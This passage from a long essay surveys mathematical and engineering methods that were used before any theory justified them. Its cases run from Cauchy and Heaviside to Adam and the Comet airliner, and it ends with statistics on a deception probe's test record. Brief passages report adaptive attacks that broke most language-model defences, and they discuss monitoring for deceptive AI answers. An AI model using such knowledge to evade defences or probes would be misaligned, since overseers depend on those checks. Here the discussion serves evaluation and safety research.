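$$r_n(1/n)=\sum_{k>n}\frac{\sin(k/n)}{k}\approx\int_1^\infty\frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt\approx 0.62 .$$

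Adding more terms moves the large remainder closer to $x = 0$ but doesn't shrink it. At each fixed $x$ the remainder tends to zero, so the series converges.

The proof works if we require uniform convergence, meaning that the largest value of $|r_n(x)|$ over the interval shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A single large $n$ then makes both remainders in the inequality small. Cauchy published a revised theorem in 1853, after decades of silence on the subject. It required the sum of the terms from $u_n$ up to any later term to become "always" infinitely small when $n$ is infinitely large.

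Historians often read Cauchy's 1853 requirement as uniform convergence. Bascelli and colleagues object that his wording has nothing like the modern "for every tolerance there is an $n$", and think that "always" extends the requirement to infinitesimal values of $x$, such as $1/n$ for an infinite $n$. Robinson proved that a requirement of this kind is equivalent to uniform convergence in his number system, so the dispute affects the history more than the mathematics. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports that Robinson considered the 1821 theorem incorrect as stated, because it required convergence only at ordinary points, and the 1853 theorem correct.

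The original theorem does hold for power series, such as $1+x+x^2+\cdots$, inside the interval where they converge. Mathematicians knew these series best, and testing the theorem on a thousand of them would have revealed no exceptions.

### Dirichlet's principle

Bernhard Riemann relied on a different unproved step in the 1850s. Suppose we know the temperature along the edge of a metal plate and want the steady temperature $u$ at every point inside. It has to satisfy Laplace's equation, $u_{xx}+u_{yy}=0$, where the subscripts stand for second derivatives in the two directions. According to Dirichlet's principle, which Riemann named after his teacher Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet, the solution is the function that minimises

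$$D[u]=\iint (u_x^2+u_y^2)\,dx\,dy$$

among all functions with the right values on the edge.

A thin rod shows how this works. Let it have length 1, with one end at temperature 0 and the other at 1, so that the quantity to minimise is the integral of $u'^2$. Write any candidate as $u=x+v$, where $v$ is zero at both ends. Then

$$\int_0^1(1+v')^2dx=1+2\bigl(v(1)-v(0)\bigr)+\int_0^1 v'^2dx=1+\int_0^1 v'^2dx .$$

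This is smallest when $v$ is zero everywhere, so the temperature rises steadily along the rod. The straight line also satisfies Laplace's equation, which in one dimension is $u''=0$.

For the rod, the calculation produces the minimising function. For a plate of arbitrary shape, there is usually no formula for that function. Riemann, like Gauss and Dirichlet, knew that the integral can't be negative, so its possible values have a greatest lower bound. He assumed without proof that some function reaches that bound.

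In 1870 Weierstrass showed that this kind of reasoning can fail. He asked for the function $y$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ that minimises

$$J[y]=\int_{-1}^{1}x^2\,y'^2\,dx ,$$

with fixed end values $y(-1)=a$ and $y(1)=b$ that are not equal. Consider a function that stays at $a$ until $x=-\delta$, climbs in a straight line to $b$ at $x=\delta$, and stays there. Its slope on the climb is $(b-a)/2\delta$, so

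$$J=\frac{(b-a)^2}{4\delta^2}\cdot\frac{2\delta^3}{3}=\frac{(b-a)^2\,\delta}{6} .$$

We can bring $J$ as close to zero as we like by making $\delta$ smaller, and rounding off the corners changes $J$ very little. But no allowed function makes $J$ exactly zero. Its slope would have to be zero at every $x$ other than 0, and therefore at 0 too if the slope is continuous. The function would then be constant, which is impossible because its end values differ.

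Weierstrass's counterexample used a different integral from the one in Dirichlet's principle, so it showed that Riemann's argument for the principle was invalid without showing that the principle was false. Hermann Schwarz, Carl Neumann and Henri Poincaré later solved the temperature problem by other methods, which meant that people who had used the principle had often reached a correct answer through a faulty derivation.

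David Hilbert restored the principle itself around 1900. He started with a sequence of functions whose integrals approach the greatest lower bound. He then had to prove that some of these functions converge to an allowed function, and that its integral is no larger than the bound. In Weierstrass's problem, the functions climb more and more steeply and converge to one with a jump at 0, which is not allowed. Hilbert ruled this out for Dirichlet's integral under suitable conditions on the region and the edge values.

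For instance, at least one function with the given edge values must have a finite integral. Even for a circular plate, some continuous edge temperatures give every candidate function an infinite integral. The temperature problem still has a solution then, but minimising the integral can't find it. Hilbert's proof therefore confirmed most earlier uses of the principle, but for a narrower range of cases than Riemann had assumed.

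### Heaviside's operational calculus

The idea of treating differentiation as something one can multiply and divide by goes back to Leibniz, and nineteenth-century British mathematicians such as George Boole developed it. Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English telegraph engineer, pushed it much further. Suppose a switch connects a battery to a coil at time 0, and the current $y$ then follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt}+ay=1,\qquad y(0)=0 ,$$

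where $a$ depends on the coil. Heaviside would write $p$ for $d/dt$, so that the equation becomes $(p+a)y=1$, and solve it by algebra:

$$y=\frac{1}{p+a}\,1=\left(\frac1p-\frac{a}{p^2}+\frac{a^2}{p^3}-\cdots\right)1 .$$

Since $p$ is differentiation, $1/p$ has to be integration, starting from time 0. Integrating the constant 1 once gives $t$, twice gives $t^2/2$, and three times gives $t^3/6$. Therefore

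$$y=t-\frac{at^2}{2}+\frac{a^2t^3}{6}-\cdots=\frac{1-e^{-at}}{a} .$$

This is correct. The current starts at zero and levels off at $1/a$.

However, ordinary algebra also allows the expansion $1/(p+a)=1/a-p/a^2+p^2/a^3-\cdots$. If we take the derivative of the constant 1 to be zero, this gives $y=1/a$, the final current with no build-up. Nothing in the algebra favours one expansion over the other. Heaviside went on to use even stranger objects, such as $\sqrt p$, or half a differentiation. He needed it for long cables, and it turned the constant 1 into $1/\sqrt{\pi t}$.

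The Royal Society made Heaviside a Fellow in 1891 and published the first two parts of his long paper on operators, but it declined the third in 1894 after a referee objected to the reasoning. Heaviside regarded mathematics as partly an experimental subject and was content to check a method by its results. This is a reasonable policy for a circuit, since an engineer can put the answer back into the equation or measure the current.

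Later mathematicians justified most of his method with the Laplace transform, which replaces a function $y(t)$ by

$$Y(s)=\int_0^\infty e^{-st}y(t)\,dt .$$

Integration by parts turns $dy/dt$ into $sY(s)-y(0)$. The coil equation becomes $(s+a)Y=1/s$, and so

$$Y=\frac{1}{s(s+a)}=\frac1a\left(\frac1s-\frac1{s+a}\right),$$

which is the transform of $(1-e^{-at})/a$. Dividing by $s+a$ is now just division by a number. The British mathematician Thomas Bromwich gave an integral for getting back from $Y$ to $y$, and Mathias Lerch had proved in 1903 that each $Y$ comes from essentially one $y$.

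The transform makes the method's conditions explicit. Heaviside could treat $p$ as a plain multiplier because his system started from rest. Otherwise, he would have had to include the term $y(0)$. The integral must also converge, which it doesn't for a function that grows as fast as $e^{t^2}$. The mathematician Jan Mikusiński later removed that restriction with a purely algebraic version of operational calculus.

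Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions, from the 1940s, explains what went wrong in the bad expansion. The battery voltage is not simply the constant 1. It is a step $H(t)$ that is 0 before the switch closes and 1 afterwards, and it changes infinitely fast at time 0. No ordinary function can be its derivative. Schwartz defined the derivative instead by its effect on smooth test functions $\varphi$ that are zero outside a bounded interval. Moving the derivative across by integration by parts gives

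$$\int H'(t)\,\varphi(t)\,dt=-\int_0^\infty\varphi'(t)\,dt=\varphi(0) .$$

So $H'$ is an impulse concentrated at time 0, which physicists call the delta function. The bad expansion set this impulse to zero, and so left out the build-up of the current. Restoring the impulse doesn't fix the expansion, because it becomes an infinite series of sharper and sharper impulses that doesn't converge.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

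Algebraic geometers study curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes given by polynomial equations. From about 1885 to 1935, a group centred on Rome and led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi worked out a classification of algebraic surfaces that mathematicians still regard as a breakthrough. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) translates Castelnuovo's 1928 description of how he and Enriques worked. They imagined a large number of surfaces and sorted them into two display cases, one for the well-behaved surfaces and one for the rest. They looked for properties that might hold in both, tested each guess on newly constructed surfaces, and tried to prove only the guesses that survived.

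Castelnuovo was careful to mark which of his claims were unproved. In 1889 he used the principle that the number of solutions to a geometric problem stays the same when a curve breaks up into simpler ones. For example, we can count the points where two ellipses meet by replacing each ellipse with a pair of lines. Each line in one pair meets each line in the other once, which makes four points, and two ellipses do meet in four points if we include complex and repeated ones. The count fails if the pairs have a line in common. For the harder case he needed, Castelnuovo admitted that he relied more on intuition and various checks than on proof. Klein gave a topological proof in 1892, and Severi gave an algebraic one in 1921.

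Enriques was less patient with proofs. After he and his student Fabio Conforto had tried in vain to prove a statement, Conforto told him that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto couldn't see the dog. Years later, Conforto thought the statement might still lack a satisfactory proof. Enriques knew how foundations had mattered elsewhere, and discussed calculus and minimisation problems in an essay now available in English, *The significance of criticism of principles in the development of mathematics* (2025).

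The gap that troubled the school most was in a theorem about how curves move on a surface. Geometers could compute a number $q$, the irregularity, for any surface, and the theorem equates it with the number of dimensions in which a curve can move to give essentially different curves. Enriques published a proof in 1904 that depends on curves infinitely close to a given one. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, reconstructs a key step in modern notation. Where the curves $u=0$ and $v=0$ cross, their union is $uv=0$. Push it slightly, by a small parameter $t$, to get

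$$uv+t(au+bv)=(u+tb)(v+ta)-abt^2 .$$

If we drop $t^2$, as early users of calculus dropped $o^2$, the right-hand side factorises, so the new curve still consists of two pieces. Mumford confirms this step is sound.

But a movement that is possible when we ignore $t^2$ may not be the beginning of any real movement. Enriques later explained this difficulty using the example of surfaces that touch along a curve. For example, the flat surface $z=0$ and the trough $z=y^2$ meet only along the line at the bottom of the trough. A point on the flat surface at a small sideways distance $t$ from the line is only $t^2$ below the trough, so to first order it lies on both surfaces, although it is actually on only the flat one. By Enriques's account, everyone accepted his 1904 proof until critics raised this objection.

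Poincaré had proved the theorem by analysis in 1910, but the Italians wanted a geometric proof. Enriques offered another argument in 1936 and called it "fully rigorous". When Castelnuovo edited Enriques's posthumous book, he wrote that the argument had "many gaps". Mumford credits Enriques with a nearly complete proof, and thinks he had the right ideas about infinitely close curves but did not know how to define them precisely. He considers the argument about as rigorous as Leibniz's calculus. A full proof by algebraic geometry needed tools that Oscar Zariski, André Weil, Jean-Pierre Serre and Alexander Grothendieck introduced later.

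Other claims were false. In 1946 Severi published what he took to be a proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. Castelnuovo's way of testing a guess on new surfaces is sensible, but it could not expose this error until somebody thought of the right surface. De Toffoli and Fontanari say that false statements were a particular problem in Severi's last period. Mumford contrasts Enriques, whose intuition seemed never to fail him, with Severi, whose extrapolations were "sometimes quite wrong". *Francesco Severi* (2018), a study of Severi's thought, calls Mumford rather hard on him. It quotes a defender who points out that if errors and gaps were grounds for ignoring papers, few later ones on one of Severi's main subjects would survive either.

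De Toffoli and Fontanari think that the school declined because its members could not always break their arguments into steps that others could check. As a result, errors went unnoticed in print, and people without Enriques's gift could not carry on his work. Mumford recalls in *My Introduction to Schemes and Functors* (2009) that when he began studying the subject around 1956, the Italian school was no longer active and Zariski was trying to make its results rigorous with new algebraic methods. In the mid-1960s Mumford began applying Grothendieck's techniques to Enriques's ideas. Many of the Italians' results survived, including their classification of surfaces, but later geometers took decades to establish which ones held.

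## Algorithms and structures used before their theory

Engineers and programmers also use methods that nobody has fully justified, and they usually can't wait decades for a proof. The consequences vary widely. The simplex method, a standard tool for planning production and transport, ran quickly for half a century before anyone could explain why, and the lack of an explanation did little harm. The Comet, the first jet airliner, passed its makers' tests, but two later broke up in the air.

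### The simplex method

A linear program is the problem of maximising a quantity such as profit, subject to limits such as the hours available on each machine. In symbols, we maximise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\le b$, where $x$ lists $d$ decisions and each of the $n$ rows of $A$ and $b$ is one limit. The allowed choices of $x$ form a solid with flat faces, and the best choice is normally at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, first used in 1948, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better. The rule for choosing an edge is called a pivot rule. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*.

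In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found problems on which the method is extremely slow. In three dimensions, their solid is a slightly squashed cube such as

$$0\le x_1\le 1,\qquad 0.1x_1\le x_2\le 1-0.1x_1,\qquad 0.1x_2\le x_3\le 1-0.1x_2 ,$$

and the aim is to make $x_3$ as large as possible. The best corner is one edge away from the corner where every variable is zero. But there is also a route on which $x_3$ takes the values 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.99 and 1. It improves at every step and visits all eight corners. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, and Dantzig's rule takes the long route if the problem is scaled suitably. With 50 variables it would need about $10^{15}$ steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. Researchers have since found examples of exponential slowness for almost every major pivot rule.

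These examples did not make the method's answers any less trustworthy. When the simplex method finds a best corner, it also produces a list of numbers $y\ge 0$ with $A^\top y=c$. For every allowed $x$,

$$c^\top x=y^\top Ax\le y^\top b ,$$

so a solution that reaches $y^\top b$ is the best possible. Anyone can check this with a little arithmetic, without knowing how the program found the solution. Only the speed lacked a theory, and a user with a slow run could stop it and try another rule.

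Mathematicians first tried to explain the speed by studying random linear programs. Real ones have a recognisable structure that random ones lack, so it was unclear how much this explained. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a better approach, which they first presented in 2001. In smoothed analysis, the subject of Spielman and Teng's *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2008), an adversary picks the worst problem it can, and then random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every entry of $A$ and $b$ slightly. The smoothed complexity is

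$$\max_{\bar A,\,\bar b,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{steps needed for } \bar A+\hat A,\ \bar b+\hat b,\ c\bigr],$$

where $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are the noise and each row of $(\bar A,\bar b)$ has length at most 1. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method this grows only polynomially with $n$, $d$ and $1/\sigma$. The slow examples are therefore rare in a specific sense, which is that small errors in the data almost always destroy them.

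Their bound was about $n^{86}d^{55}\sigma^{-30}$ steps, which is useless as a forecast, since ten constraints alone contribute a factor of $10^{86}$. Later papers reduced it greatly. The bound in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2022) grows as $\sigma^{-3/2}d^{13/4}\log^{7/4}n$, and Bach and Huiberts lowered this to $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}\log^{7/4}n$ in 2025. Making the noise a hundred times smaller raises the original bound by a factor of $10^{60}$, the 2022 bound by 1,000 and the 2025 bound by 10. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method can have a much better dependence on the noise, because some noisy solids have corners about $\sigma^{-1/2}$ edges apart.

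Even so, $d^{11/4}$ is far from the roughly linear growth users see, and the proof covers a version of the algorithm that was designed for the proof and chooses part of its route at random. Real problems also contain many exact zeros, which the noise would replace with small numbers. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) proposes to go further than this framework.

### Adam

Adam is the most popular optimiser for neural networks, meaning the algorithm that decides how far to adjust each weight after each batch of training data. For a single weight $x$, let $g_t$ be the slope of the loss on batch $t$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, Adam computes

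$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of recent slopes, and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the step size similar for weights with large slopes and weights with small ones.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam with what they took to be a proof that it converges. They measured its performance by regret, the total loss minus the loss that the best fixed weight would have had,

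$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_t)-\min_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x),$$

and claimed that the average regret $R_T/T$ goes to zero. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar pointed out that the claim was mistaken and gave a counterexample.

A simple version restricts $x$ to values between $-1$ and $1$ and cycles through the losses $(2+\delta)x$, $-x$ and $-x$, with a small positive $\delta$. The losses add up to $\delta x$ per cycle, so the best choice is $x=-1$. With $\beta_1=\beta_2=0$, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is the sign of the slope, so the large slope moves $x$ no further than a small one. Adam therefore takes one step left and two right in each cycle, and drifts to $x=1$, the worst choice. Its loss there is $2\delta$ per cycle above the best, so its average regret settles at $2\delta/3$.

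Larger values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ weaken this effect without removing it, because a large slope still increases the $v_t$ that Adam divides it by. The 2018 counterexample required $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$ and very large slopes for settings close to 1. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, proved that the three repeating losses make Adam fail for every fixed choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, provided $\delta$ is small enough for that choice. The same result holds when the losses are drawn at random in the same proportions.

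Once Adam's settings are fixed, there is a problem on which it fails to converge, but researchers have also proved that if the problem is fixed first, there are settings with which Adam converges on it. Reddi and colleagues proposed their own repair, AMSGrad, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019). AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far, so the effect of a large slope doesn't fade. Its proof was also flawed. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) showed that the proof treated some settings as equal when they were not, and supplied a new one.

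Developers hardly changed their practice after the 2018 counterexample. They trained BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with Adam or a close variant, using $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2$ of 0.95 or 0.999, which are settings the counterexample covers. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad. Staying with Adam is reasonable, since developers chose it for its results rather than its theorem. They also watch the loss during training, so they would notice if a model drifted steadily towards the worst possible weights.

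The theory did correct a false claim and explain a specific way Adam can fail, which suggests what to change if a training run goes wrong. It has also exposed subtler errors. Heilman and Mohanty cite a proof that, for a class of simple random problems, Adam converges to the true minimum only if the data distribution is symmetric. A developer watching the loss might miss a small bias of this kind, because nobody knows the lowest loss a large network could have reached.

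### Defences against adversarial images

An attacker can often make a neural network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. The usual attack computes how the network's output responds to each pixel and changes the pixels in the most damaging direction. Researchers proposed many defences and tested them against such attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined a group of recent defences and broke most of them. Many had worked only by making the damaging direction hard to compute, for example by adding a processing step with no usable slope. Athalye and his colleagues replaced such steps with smooth approximations, and the attacks worked again. The original tests had shown that particular attacks failed, but an attacker who knows about a defence can design a new attack.

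Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against all attacks up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible version for Gaussian noise. It starts with an ordinary classifier $f$. To label an image $x$, it makes many copies, adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. The smoothed classifier is therefore

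$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The program then uses the counts to compute a lower limit $p$ on the probability of the winning label, at a confidence level such as 99.9%. If $p$ is above one half, the label cannot change for any image within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

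To derive the formula, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies leave the region where $f$ gives the winning label. Of all regions that contain a fraction $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most copies lies on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, this region contains a fraction $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ of the cloud, which stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other region keeps at least this fraction, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

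For example, if $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could change 40 values by 0.1 each, for a distance of 0.63, without affecting the label. But a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 150,000 values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee only covers changes of less than half a brightness level per value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

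As with certified circuits, the guarantee covers only stability, not correctness. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions around adversarial images, where the smoothed classifier keeps giving the wrong label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and this form of smoothing doesn't certify regions of other shapes, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. A small rotation, for example, moves many pixels and usually falls far outside the certified radius.

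Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since certifying one image may require tens of thousands of runs of the network. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an existing image-generation model to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it.

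Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack, while accuracy measured without a certificate is an upper limit, since a better attack can only reduce it. The most durable defence without a certificate is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. By 2025 the best classifiers trained this way still got about a quarter of the small images in the CIFAR-10 collection wrong under standard attacks, and certified accuracy against changes of the same size was much lower. Defences for language models have also failed against better attacks. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompts designed to make language models misbehave. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

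### The Comet

The Comet's makers, de Havilland, knew the aircraft went beyond previous experience and tested it more than the rules required. At cruising height, the net outward pressure on the cabin was about 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. British rules required a cabin to survive one and a third times its working pressure without lasting deformation, and de Havilland tested two cabin sections to twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company and the regulator both believed that a cabin passing this test would not fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

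In 1953, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, regulators began to propose fatigue tests for pressurised cabins. De Havilland took the front section that it had already overloaded and pressurised it thousands more times. The section survived 18,000 pressurisations in all before cracking at the corner of a window. The company expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 flights, so this seemed ample.

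On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline grounded the fleet while engineers modified every part they thought might have caused the accident, but they did not suspect metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights. All 56 people on the two aircraft died.

Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin failed after 3,060 pressurisations, including 1,230 from its time in service. The test left out engine vibration and some other loads, and one investigator estimated that the result was equivalent to about 2,500 real flights.

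The test section had lasted about six times as long as this cabin. Sir Arnold Hall, who directed the research establishment that ran the tank test, suggested to the inquiry that the early overloading might have prolonged the section's life. Measurements on the third Comet gave a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the corner of a window at working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches. Simply doubling the measured figure for the overload test gives 86,000, well above the metal's strength of about 65,000. The section survived because the metal at the corners stretched permanently and relieved the stress. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats Hall's suggestion as established and concludes that the stretching made the metal more resistant to fatigue in the places where the aircraft in service were weakest.

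Chance could explain part of the difference. Experience suggested that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures could vary by a factor of nine or more. The three complete aircraft failed at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 pressurisations, a range of just over three to one, but the test section's 18,000 was 20 times the lowest of these. Even if nobody had overloaded the test section, it would have been a single specimen, and the engineers could not have known whether it was a strong or a weak one. It also had a stiff bulkhead close to its windows, where the real cabin had none.

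De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he had known overloading might prolong the section's life, but he thought the margin was large enough to cover that effect. The court accepted this as reasonable given the knowledge of the time. A 1956 British rule required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that they had not used for earlier strength tests.

Later experiments suggested that inspection would have given little warning. For *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962), Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris tested another Comet under pressure alone and saw the first crack after 5,248 cycles. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of the structure's life had been used up. They concluded that the usual simplifications in fatigue tests were likely to make a structure last longer in the test than in service.

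### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Engineers had a widely accepted theory for long suspension bridges when they designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. The theory predicts how far the cables and roadway bend together under a steady load. Because heavy cables resist changes in shape, it allowed a shallower and lighter roadway than older bridges had. Leon Moisseiff, the bridge's designer, took this further than any engineer before him, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022). The bridge was also the first of its type to use solid girders instead of open trusses, so the wind had to pass above and below the deck, according to The Engineer.

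The roadway of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to rise and fall in waves while workers were still building it, but nobody believed this made the bridge unsafe. On the morning of 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour made the deck rise and fall 38 times a minute. The deck then began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting the roadway up to 45 degrees each way. By the end of the morning, most of the main span had fallen into the water.

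Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind. It failed because the wind caused excessive oscillations, and they warned that calculations of stiffness against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". A simple model of a twisting deck shows the difference. If $\theta$ is the angle of twist, then

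$$I\ddot\theta+(c-w)\dot\theta+k\theta=M .$$

Here $I$ is the deck's resistance to angular acceleration, $k$ its stiffness, $c$ the friction that damps the motion, and $M$ a steady twisting force. The term $w$ is energy that the moving deck takes from the wind. A static calculation ignores both terms that involve motion and gives $\theta=M/k$, which can be small. But if the wind is strong enough to make $w$ greater than $c$, even the slightest twist grows with every swing, and a correct static calculation would not show this.

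Experts still disagree about exactly how the motion began. The 1941 investigators noted that wind had wrecked much lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but engineers had not realised that it would affect one so large. They also thought that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any practical length, and that further research would mainly make bridges cheaper. This meant that engineers could make a bridge safe with a deeper and stiffer deck, even without the missing theory. The replacement bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep.

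### Comparing the cases

| Case | How soon errors appeared | Independent check on the answers | Cost of failure | When a sound theory arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Quickly on familiar curves | Older geometry, measurement | A wrong calculation | Nineteenth century; confirmed most results |
| Cauchy's sum theorem | 5 years | Known series | A false theorem | Decades later, with a stronger condition |
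| Dirichlet's principle | About 20 years | Other ways to solve the same problem | An invalid proof | About 1900, for fewer cases |
| Heaviside's calculus | Quickly | The original equation, measurement | A wrong calculation | Decades later |
| Italian algebraic geometry | Up to 50 years | Few | False theorems, decades of repair | Decades later |
| Simplex method | During the run | A short proof with each answer | A slow run | From 2001; still incomplete |
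| Adam | During training, if large | Measured loss, but not the lowest possible loss | A wasted training run | From 2018; practice hardly changed |
| Adversarial defences | When a skilled attacker tried | Stronger attacks | Depends on the use | Partial, for small changes |
| Comet | About 1,000 flights | A fatigue test on an unused, complete cabin | 56 deaths | After the deaths |
| Tacoma Narrows | Motion at once, but not the danger | Tests of models in wind | The bridge | After the collapse |

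Methods without a theory did the least harm where people could check each answer independently of the method. Users can easily see when a linear program runs slowly or a prediction for a circuit is wrong, and they can try something else. Italian geometers had few such checks, so false theorems survived for decades, but they could withdraw a theorem once somebody found the error. The Comet's engineers had a check, but their test specimen was stronger than the aircraft it represented, and they could not undo the failures that followed.

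Having a theory early did not always help. Moisseiff's theory was correct for steady loads, and it probably made engineers more confident about a bridge whose safety it could not establish. Adam had a published theorem from the start, and the theorem's failure mattered little because developers had better evidence of how well Adam worked. These cases suggest asking how people would find out that an alignment method had failed, and whether they could still do something about it. A deception probe's failure would be hard to detect because deceptive answers are so hard to label.

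These cases are a biased sample of unproved methods. Historians of mathematics write about methods that later turned out to be sound, and most abandoned methods are forgotten. Suppose 20 of 100 unproved methods are eventually vindicated, and people remember all 20 but only five of the 80 failures. The success rate among remembered methods would be 80%, although the true rate is 20%. Engineering has the opposite bias, because a bridge collapse leads to an inquiry, while a bridge whose design was justified by an equally weak argument gets no attention if it stays up.

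A fairer estimate needs a list of methods drawn up before anyone knows which ones worked. Athalye and his colleagues came close in 2018 by taking their list of defences against adversarial examples from a single conference rather than picking famous successes or failures. Most of those defences had passed their developers' own tests but failed within months.

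## What passed tests show, and what a larger model changes

A perfect test score is compatible with a range of true failure rates. The laboratory's deception probe missed none of 3,000 deceptive transcripts. If those transcripts were drawn independently from the same population as the deceptive answers that will occur in use, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the probe's miss rate.

### Zero misses in 3,000 trials

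Suppose the probe misses a fraction $p$ of the deceptive answers in the population. It catches one random answer with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent answers in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high miss rate makes a perfect score unlikely, so we look for the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

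The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, and that of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. For $n=3{,}000$, the limit is about 1 miss in 1,000. A probe with this test record could still miss up to about 1,000 of every million deceptive answers from a model in use. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the laboratory would have to test the probe on about three million deceptive transcripts without a miss.

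The 95% confidence means that if the true miss rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of laboratories running this test would get a perfect score. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular probe's miss rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible the various miss rates were before the test.

The number of independent trials can be much smaller than the number of transcripts. If the laboratory wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the probe treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%. A probe that flags every text would get a perfect score on deceptive transcripts, so the laboratory also has to count false alarms on honest ones.

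### Very rare failures

Engineers who write software for aircraft have faced this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

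Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could show sooner that software meets the aviation target by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first repair and the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

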